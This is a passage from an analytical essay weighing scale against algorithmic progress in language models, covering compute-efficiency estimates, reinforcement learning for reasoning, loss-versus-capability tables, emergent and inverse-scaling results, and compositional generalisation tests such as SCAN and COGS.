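where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because many models share some benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that nobody has tested on the same one. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

They then related capability to training compute F:

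C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each family trained with one recipe. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A recipe improved by that amount can reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six.

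The same numbers can divide a year's progress between compute and methods. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. Better methods contributed 0.30 of that, or 54 percent, leaving 0.25 for compute. A gain of 0.25 from compute alone requires about 4.5 times as much compute, which is close to the 4.1-fold annual growth that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models. The match is encouraging, although the 0.55 and the 0.30 come from slightly different sets of models.

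The split depends heavily on k, however, and each LLaMA family gives a different value:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from recipes | Share of the 0.55 | Compute saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 55% | 5× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 47% | 4× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 73% | 20× |

If more compute improves capability only a little, more of the progress is attributed to methods. Each family has only four models, and once Ho and colleagues allow for statistical uncertainty, the compute needed to reach a given capability could be falling by a factor of anywhere from 1 to 50 a year. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result.

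Once a model has reached a given benchmark score, the training compute needed to match it falls by an estimated factor of 16 to 60 a year. These figures probably overstate the improvement in methods. Later models are more likely to have seen the test questions or to have trained on tasks chosen to resemble them, and more of them have had reasoning training. A small model that learns from a large model's outputs also benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total, which is why Ho and colleagues left such distilled models out of their estimate. The high figures are useful for predicting how soon a model trained with less compute will match last year's best one, but much less useful for explaining how the best one reached its score.

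### A gap that widens with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold improvement. They took a small Transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a set loss. Most of the changes had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to Transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate factors gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better text and better tokenisers brings the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

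Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that some methods save more compute as models grow. They trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and Transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the gap was about 77 times.

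Most other changes did not follow this pattern. A "retro" Transformer, without the improvements made after 2017, trailed the modern one by about the same factor at every size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for 2023:

| Innovation | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
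| Dividing compute between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues advised | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The product is about 3,360, within a factor of seven of the earlier estimate. But they think the decade's progress in methods might have been worth only a factor of 20 at small scale, less than the gain from better hardware.

A 29-million-parameter model trained at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates to more than 100,000 times as much computation. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the 352 a great deal, though the top two rows still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25 percent. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs carefully, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also left out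 the choice of text, which Patel and Han found to matter more than the choice of model. The evidence that the gap widens within the tested range is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

If the gap does widen with scale, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between scale and method. Suppose an LSTM needs 10 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with one unit, and 40 times as much to match one trained with 100 units. A 100-unit Transformer then performs as well as a 4,000-unit LSTM. Starting from a one-unit LSTM, if the design changes first, it contributes a factor of 10 and the extra compute a factor of 400. If the compute increases first, it contributes a factor of 100 and the new design a factor of 40. On a logarithmic scale, the new design gets 28 percent of the credit in the first case and 44 percent in the second. The shares differ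 because the new design and the extra compute together produce an additional factor of four that neither produces alone.

The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise alike. The series becomes 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so by that comparison there is no progress. A company can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress when it has only enlarged a fixed design.

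That helps the case for scale, especially in the broad sense. Both large items in the table were public by mid-2022, so most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct would count as existing technique. It also casts doubt on the 54 to 46 split, because Ho and colleagues assumed that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. They acknowledge that they had too little data to test this.

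### How rewards for right answers lengthen the working

Neither study covers the method that changed language models most after 2023, which is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one common version, each step of training goes like this:

1. The program gives the model a problem whose answer it knows, for example the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5.
2. The model writes eight attempts. They differ because it picks each token at random according to its own probabilities.
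3. A checker looks only at the final answers. Suppose two attempts end with the right one, which is 1. They get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, for an average of 0.25.
4. The program subtracts the average, giving the right attempts +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make every token of the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token of the wrong ones somewhat less likely.

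A network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that answers at once can do very little reasoning. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more, even though nothing here rewards length. To find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, for example, the model can write down that 7 leaves remainder 2, that 2⁴ leaves remainder 1, and that 100 is a multiple of 4, and then read and build on each line.

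Suppose half the attempts at such problems are short and succeed 10 percent of the time, while the other half include written steps and succeed 30 percent of the time. Three quarters of the successes will then include written steps, and training will make such steps more common. In the next round, training will likewise favor attempts in which the model checks a step, or abandons a bad approach and starts again. After many thousands of rounds, the model may write pages before it answers, though no person has shown it how long to think.

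Step 4 also explains why reinforcement learning needs a good model to start from. If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is about 34 percent. If each has a one in a thousand chance, it is less than 1 percent, and most of the compute is wasted. Pretraining that raises the initial success rate reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, so here too the gains from scale and from method multiply each other.

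### What more reinforcement learning has bought

Most of the public evidence on the gains shows when they occurred, not how much compute they took. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the method of Ho and colleagues with different units. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning training. Companies may also have improved other aspects of their reasoning models, so the eight-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

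The timing fits only roughly, because a separate Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before those models came out. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, but their detector is imprecise. On simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38 percent of the time.

In a late-2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that each company may have had a single speed-up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The two separate dates make an industry-wide cause, such as better chips, less likely. If this is right, more reinforcement learning brings a lasting increase in the rate of progress, but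 simply continuing it should not be expected to double the rate again.

Ivanov estimated the contribution from outside pretraining more directly. Among downloadable reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, scores on the index rose 52 percent as fast as the best downloadable model's score, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. So roughly half the progress would have happened without any improvement in prediction. This estimate is not comparable to the 54 percent that Ho and colleagues attribute to recipes, because their figure includes better pretraining. Ivanov doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

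DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose coding scores kept rising as reinforcement learning continued, is the closest we have to a curve of performance against compute. The result is reason to expect further gains, but it covers only one model on automatically checked tasks, which isn't enough to forecast the effect of ten or a hundred times more compute.

### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

The figures Kaplan published in December 2026 show most clearly how far loss and capability can diverge, although Kaplan still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The table gives the values from Anthropic's charts as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports them. The score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

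| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

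Losses can be compared only between models from the same company, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, which affects comparisons between the two companies but not between models from one company.

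GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and raised the score by 10 points. At that ratio, matching o3's score by lowering the loss alone would have required a loss of about 0.84. This would have taken nearly three years at the rate the loss of OpenAI's models was falling before 2026. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two models, but it gives an idea of how much OpenAI gained by changing the method.

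Compute-based estimates roughly agree on the size of the gain from reasoning. GPT-4o is at 1.77 and o1 at 2.28 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. With their average k, achieving that difference through pretraining would take about 21 times the compute, or between 13 and 70 times with the k values from the separate LLaMA families. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about tenfold.

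The Claude models show progress from both scale and new methods. Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic's Sonnet models gained 10.5 points while their loss stayed the same. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the internal model of November 2026, the score rose by a further 45.8 points and the loss fell by 0.054. Better prediction surely helped, but Anthropic was also changing its reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. According to Faisal, Kaplan treats loss as setting a rough minimum for what a model can do but no maximum, which fits the table well.

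Kaplan claims more broadly that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years. The evidence is that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. If compute had grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3, the rate for notable models, a leading model in 2026 would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 15 times Kaplan's upper limit for those Claude models.

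According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the ceiling includes reinforcement learning. But a reply in the same thread points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded it. If they did, scale would account for more of the best scores than the headline claim suggests.

### Experiments need compute as well

A supporter of scale can accept all of this and argue that the better methods themselves depended on compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it for experiments and synthetic data as well as for training the final model. A count of the operations in one training run omits most of this compute.

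Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt to describe how the inputs combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone, human or AI, speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46. Doubling compute alone speeds it up by a factor of 1.37, and doubling both doubles the pace. METR had estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share to under half. The formula's exponents are assumptions, so it is more useful for showing why both inputs matter than for calculating exact shares.

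The LSTM experiments provide a more concrete reason, because the advantage they measured grew with scale. A laboratory with only enough compute to reach the easiest loss target would have seen a factor of 8, while one with more compute saw 29. A method like this may look unimpressive in a small test, and one that looks worse than its rival there could in principle win in a large test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover as well as less valuable to use.

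This is a strong argument that AI progress would slow down if compute stopped growing. It is weaker support for the claim in the 2022 survey, which was about larger versions of techniques that already existed. That claim doesn't cover a new technique, even if a company spent a billion dollars of computing time finding it.

### The narrow sense and the broad sense

Scale alone did not bring language models to their present level. Developers also kept changing their methods, and by most of these estimates the changes were worth at least a doubling of compute every year. The survey's statement was about the whole century, though, so the remaining question is whether the methods of mid-2022 could eventually have caught up. If better methods are worth a factor of 2.83 to 6 in compute each year, four and a half years of them are worth a factor of roughly 100 to 3,000. A model built with mid-2022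 methods would then need between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ operations to match one that uses 10²⁶ today. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the money that buys 10²⁶ operations today would buy that many in 14 to 24 years.

The supply of text is a bigger obstacle. Under Hoffmann's rule, a hundred times the compute requires ten times the tokens, so a recipe that uses 30 trillion now would need 300 trillion, which is about all the public human text there is. The calculation also assumes that the newer methods save the same factor at every scale and that next-token prediction alone would eventually produce what reinforcement learning produces. If either assumption is wrong, the old recipe might never match the newer methods. The narrow claim isn't refuted as a forecast, but it depends on several conditions that nobody has shown to hold.

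The claim fits the record much better in its broad sense, with mid-2022 as the date. Some later efficiency gains came from using methods of that time at larger scale, and more compute could replace most of the newer changes to architecture and optimisers. Whether the claim holds depends mainly on whether reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as an established method. If it does, most of the progress since 2022, including the year's results in mathematics, came from scaling. Otherwise, the broad claim is false for the past four years, because the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 came almost entirely from outside pretraining.

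## Does better prediction bring the abilities that tasks need?

The case for scale depends on better prediction bringing the abilities people want. This is harder to test than whether the loss falls, because a model's average loss can fall when it learns to place commas as well as when it learns to add. Abilities can also grow without better prediction, since GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 can do far more.

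### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and it collects dozens of examples. Typically, scores stay near chance while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, and then they rise. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, did clearly better, but only the full model, trained with 14 times as much compute, improved on sums with four or five digits.

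Word in Context is the example that bears most directly on scale. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected this was because it reads text only from left to right, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla also failed the test. Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, later beat chance while still reading only from left to right. Beating chance therefore did not require a new architecture, but it is far from solving the problem.

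If abilities arrive this abruptly, a model's failure today is weak evidence that a larger one will fail. But supporters of scaling can't predict from the loss curve which problems the next model will solve.

### A scoring rule that hides progress

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the abruptness usually comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

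| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens in ten, on average | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the last column barely changes at first and then rises steeply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because on 100 questions the model in the top row would score zero about nine times out of ten and appear to have no ability.

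Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. The models improved suddenly when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens had to be changed to correct each answer. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed jumps appeared under two of the 39 scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple choice also has a threshold, because a model gets no credit until it ranks the right option first.

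Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks where scores jumped suddenly, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in models whose scores were still flat. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false, because a model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong.

Some jumps in ability remain even under continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models at many points during training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the right option or the squared error of the probabilities, scores improved only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers another explanation for jumps. Networks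 that differed only in their random starting numbers fell into two clusters on an addition task, one scoring well and the other badly, even under a continuous score. If, say, 10 percent of small networks and 90 percent of large ones score well, a researcher who trains one of each will probably see a sudden new ability.

So the scoring rule explains much of the early evidence, particularly in arithmetic, but not all of it. All-or-nothing scoring is still the relevant measure for someone who needs the whole answer to be right. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) mentions a benchmark, SWE-CoWork, on which the best coding agents pass nearly two thirds of the individual checks but complete only 8 of 101 tasks. If each task had six independent checks and an agent passed each with probability 2/3, it would complete (2/3)⁶, or about 9 percent, of the tasks, which is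 close to the observed rate.

This formula assumes that a model can't recover from an error. To get a long answer of 1,000 tokens entirely right nine times out of ten, a model could then make only about one error per 9,500 tokens. The assumption doesn't hold for a model that notices a wrong step and goes back, which reinforcement learning encourages.

### When bigger models do worse

Larger language models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) reports 11 datasets of such tasks, collected through a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize.

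They suggest four causes. A model may repeat a memorised sequence instead of following an instruction, for instance by ending a proverb with its usual last word when the user has asked for a different one. It may imitate bad patterns in its training text. It may answer an easier question that resembles the real one. Or it may infer the wrong rule from correct examples in the prompt. The proverb is the most difficult case for enthusiasts of scaling, because a model that predicts ordinary text better should be more likely to give the usual ending.

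*Hindsight neglect*, one of the tasks, shows how correct examples can mislead a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the task as judging whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 percent chance of losing $50 and a 10 percent chance of winning $10 loses $44 on average, so it is not worth taking. In every example in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so the examples fit both the rule of judging a bet by its expected value and the rule of judging it by its outcome. The model is then given a bad bet that happened to win, for which the two rules give different answers. A larger model may be better at picking up a rule from examples and still wrongly judge the bet by its outcome.

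Several of these trends later reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, scores fell and then rose again in sufficiently large models. With one worked demonstration in the prompt, the trends on all 11 tasks became flat or U-shaped. When the models also wrote out intermediate steps, scores on many tasks rose with model size across the whole range. But a person had to write the demonstrations and steps for each task. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also showed a reversal on hindsight neglect, but GPT-4 had been trained with reinforcement learning in addition to being larger.

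Entrants deliberately looked for tasks on which larger models do worse, so the prize can't show how common such tasks are. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a better indication because it searches ordinary benchmarks. It identifies 115 problems on which larger models do worse, making up between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48 to 68 percent, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41 to 54 percent. The gap is partly guaranteed, because the problems were selected for the larger models' lower scores. Still, the pattern recurred in several companies' models, which luck alone wouldn't easily explain. The remedy in the title, forcing models to be brief, suggests that the larger models often had the knowledge but answered wrongly because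 they wrote too much.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows that extra reasoning can also make models do worse, at least on tasks that researchers designed to produce this effect. Together, these results rule out the simpler claim that performance on every task improves whenever the loss falls, but they don't refute the claim that scale will eventually be enough.

### How often a task follows the curve

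Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study that had tested models on 46 tasks and asked how many followed a curve of the form

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the task score and x measures how badly the model predicts a set of test text. Only 18 did, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, bounced around or showed no trend.

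Researchers can't forecast the score on 61 percent of tasks with this formula, but that doesn't mean scale fails on those tasks. A task on which large models suddenly succeed counts as irregular, and so would Word in Context.

The choice of test text mattered too. In one comparison, which of two training collections ranked higher depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on code. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's series, which uses only code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three followed different trends in each. One task showed no trend in the second study because the models, with at most a billion parameters, were too similar in loss. Some of the irregularity may therefore come from small models and would shrink with a wider range of sizes.

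In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (July 2026), Ziems, Held and colleagues tested whether larger models are better at predicting people's answers and choices. They used answers to the World Values Survey from 16 countries and Hong Kong, choices people made in psychological experiments, and an American study that had interviewed the same people since 1986. For the American study, the model had to predict what a person said in 2019 from their earlier answers.

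They first tested 85 models with the same design and training text, trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. As compute increased, loss on all three tasks fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales. The line accounted for 97 percent of the variation for the experiments, 88 percent for the long-running study and 85 percent for the opinion survey. This is scale in the narrow sense, and nobody had designed the models for social science. However, these percentages measure how closely the points follow the line, not how steep it is. A line could fit just as well if ten times the compute lowered the loss by only 1 percent.

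The team then tested how loss relates to accuracy in 35 downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the opinion and behaviour tasks looked likely to improve quickly with scale. Predicting people's later lives improved more slowly, as did predicting the opinions of groups that are rare in English web text. A few tasks, such as matching people's aversion to risk, didn't improve at all. Extra training on the tasks themselves didn't help with these either, at least in models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

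Ziems and colleagues chose models that had only been pretrained because later training tends to reduce the variety in a model's answers. If a fifth of a population disagrees with a statement, a good simulation has to disagree a fifth of the time, and an assistant trained to give the best answer may never disagree. Reinforcement learning may therefore remove an ability that the model gained from learning to predict text. If so, reinforcement learning doesn't support the broad claim about "any" important problem, even though it helps with mathematics.

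### From "jump twice" to sentences nobody has seen

Researchers have studied one of the central problems, generalising to new combinations, for long enough that their results can be traced from the start. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced the best-known test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network translates commands in simple English into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk around right" becomes RTURN WALK repeated four times. SCAN has about 21,000 commands, and researchers can choose exactly which ones a network trains on.

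The researchers divided the commands into training and test sets in three ways. With a random division, the recurrent networks of the day got almost every test command right. When the training commands needed short sequences of actions and the test commands needed longer ones, the best network got about a fifth right. In the third division, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but included other verbs in commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice". The best network got roughly 1 percent of commands like "jump twice" right.

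The failure is more understandable than it looks. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains that the networks had memorised real patterns in the training data, where "jump" never appeared next to "twice". The paper reports much better results from a network designed to separate word order from meaning, which is the kind of built-in assumption the second group of sceptics recommends. Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, found that switching to convolutional networks, a quite ordinary change, also improved results dramatically. But the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, as *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes, so they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

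Kim and Linzen's COGS (2020) made the test more like real language. The network turns an English sentence into a logical formula that records who did what to whom. "Hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and then as an object in the test. Other test sentences nest phrases more deeply than any in training, as in "the cup on the table in the room beside the hall". Networks got 96 to 99 percent of familiar kinds of sentence right, but only 16 to 35 percent of the new combinations.

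Researchers have raised these scores in several ways, and enlarging the network was not the most reliable. Csordás and colleagues (2021) raised a Transformer's score on COGS from 35 to 81 percent by adjusting its training settings and how it represents word positions. Qiu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of size on problems of this type. Pretrained models given further training on the task did no better, or did worse, as size increased up to 11 billion parameters. Models that learned from examples in the prompt improved with size, up to 540 billion parameters, but much smaller models trained on the task still outperformed them.

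Prompting worked better when the model first broke each command into parts. Zhou and colleagues (2022) had a GPT-3 model list the parts of a command, such as "jump around left" within "jump around left twice", and then translate them in order, reusing each result. With 14 worked examples, the model got at least 99 percent of SCAN right, including the long sequences, compared with 16 percent when it simply reasoned step by step. But the examples showed the model how to break a command into parts, which is much of what SCAN was meant to test.

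In 2023, Lake and Baroni returned to the problem with an ordinary Transformer trained in a different way. In each training episode they gave the words new meanings, so that "jump" might mean RUN, and showed a few examples. Memorising meanings did not help, so the network had to work them out from the examples and combine them. After this training, it made errors on fewer than 1 percent of the COGS sentences that put a known word in a new role, but it failed every time on longer outputs and deeper nesting.

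Redhardt and colleagues (2025) give the best recent support for scale. On artificial tasks, adding data and enlarging a standard network led to generalisation, as long as the training examples covered enough of the possible combinations. That condition matters because SCAN deliberately leaves some combinations out of the training data to test whether the network can handle them. Pretraining on trillions of tokens fills in most such gaps. A model trained on web text has encountered "jump" in almost every construction English allows, so it may handle new sentences very well without having the ability that Lake and Baroni were testing for.

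That may be good enough for a user, at least in English. If so, the evidence supports scale in the broad sense, which includes pretraining and decomposed prompts, both published by mid-2022. It doesn't support scale in the narrow sense, because making the same network larger, with the same training recipe, mostly didn't improve it. Models also still have gaps in languages with little text.

### From three-digit sums to open problems

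Reasoning has improved more, and faster. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its steps helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters, which was evidence in favour of scale. But such thresholds can fall. Training on written instructions also seemed to need a model of about that size, until other researchers got it to work in much smaller ones. Reinforcement learning for reasoning came next, and in July 2025 a general-purpose model from OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result.

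Developers then tried models on research mathematics. In February 2026 an OpenAI model attempted the ten problems of First Proof, which come from mathematicians' current work, and the company presented six of its answers as correct. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a central conjecture on the unit distance problem, Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Willison (2026) reports that in August an internal version of Astra solved ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, using under $2,000 of tokens for each. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes solution followed in September.

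Nobody had published these solutions, so the models can't have copied them. That meets the hardest part of the definition of reasoning, reaching correct conclusions on problems that weren't in the training data. The definition also requires reliability when the names or wording change, which a list of successes can't test. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it spent $2,000 on without success.

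The results support scale only in the broad sense, and only if reinforcement learning for reasoning counts as established by mid-2022.

### What a loss of 0.76 can explain

Pachocki links these results to prediction. KIberblick summarises which abilities appeared at each level of loss. The last column here converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | What came with it | Typical probability |
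|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Models current in November 2026 | Below 0.8 | Large gains in computer security and mathematics | Over 45% |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | Breakthroughs on open problems | 47% |

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

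A move from 40 to 47 percent matters because it applies to every token, so the effect compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a drop in loss of 0.15 per token makes the actual text e¹⁵, or over three million, times more probable. Open problems also allow little partial credit, because a proof with one fatal gap is worth almost nothing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of proving a certain theorem on each attempt. A thousand attempts then have about a 1 percent chance of producing a proof. If a better model raises the chance per attempt to 1 in 500, a thousand attempts have an 86 percent chance. Steady progress in prediction could therefore produce a sudden increase in proved theorems, even if a loss of 0.76 is not a special threshold.

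The link is plausible, but the timing can't show that the lower loss was the cause, because OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning and people were asking models much harder questions. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable, both already available, later proved one of Astra's ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Whoever gave them the problem already knew that an AI could solve it, which helps considerably in deciding where to spend effort. Even so, the proof evidently didn't require Astra, and part of the rush of results may have come from people starting to give models such problems.

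There is also evidence that a model can do research mathematics without the lower loss. GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4, but Anthropic (2026), in a roundup of February's results, says that GPT-5.2 Pro had apparently already solved some of the First Proof problems before the challenge came out. At least one prompt in the First Proof attempts told the model which type of argument to try, and OpenAI had people pick the best of several attempts on some problems. These details also make the results harder to interpret, but they don't change how well GPT-5.2 predicts text.

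Ivanov's data on downloadable models suggest that both causes are at work. A formula that used only the base model's loss and the release date explained 90 percent of the variation in capability scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. In principle, loss can even be a terrible guide to capability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss however capable it was.

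According to KIberblick, Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning raises ability dramatically without lowering the loss, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 in the table would have removed 71 percent of the avoidable loss if the lowest possible loss were 0.70, but 16 percent if it were zero.

The labels in the table also came after the results. Nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked when the figures came out. Pachocki does forecast that further field-changing abilities will appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At OpenAI's recent pace, a model at 0.76 is about five or six months from that range. But he doesn't know what the abilities will be and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them yet, so it is hard to see what result would prove him wrong.

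### Changing the loss and nothing else

A company could settle much of this with models it already knows how to build. It would pretrain several with the same recipe and text but different amounts of compute, so that they differed in loss. It would then give each model the same reinforcement learning and the same token limit for attempting a list of open problems fixed in advance, and publish every failure. If success rates rose steeply as the loss fell, better prediction would be responsible for the improvement. A second series, with one base model and increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, would show how much a model can improve without better prediction. OpenAI could also write down what it expects a model with a loss of 0.70 to do before training it.

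To test whether models can handle new combinations, researchers have to remove those combinations from the pretraining text. They could choose a few hundred uncommon verbs, delete every sentence that uses them in anything but the simplest way, and train models of increasing size on what remains. They would compare the models' accuracy on those verbs in complicated sentences with their accuracy on ordinary verbs. If the gap closed as the models grew, scale in the narrow sense would have solved the problem that SCAN posed. If the gap remained, the fluency of today's models would depend on having seen nearly everything already.

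## Factual errors and languages with little text

No training text can cover everything. Much of what people ask about appears in it only a few times or not at all, and the same is true of most sentences in most of the world's languages.

### How often a fact appears

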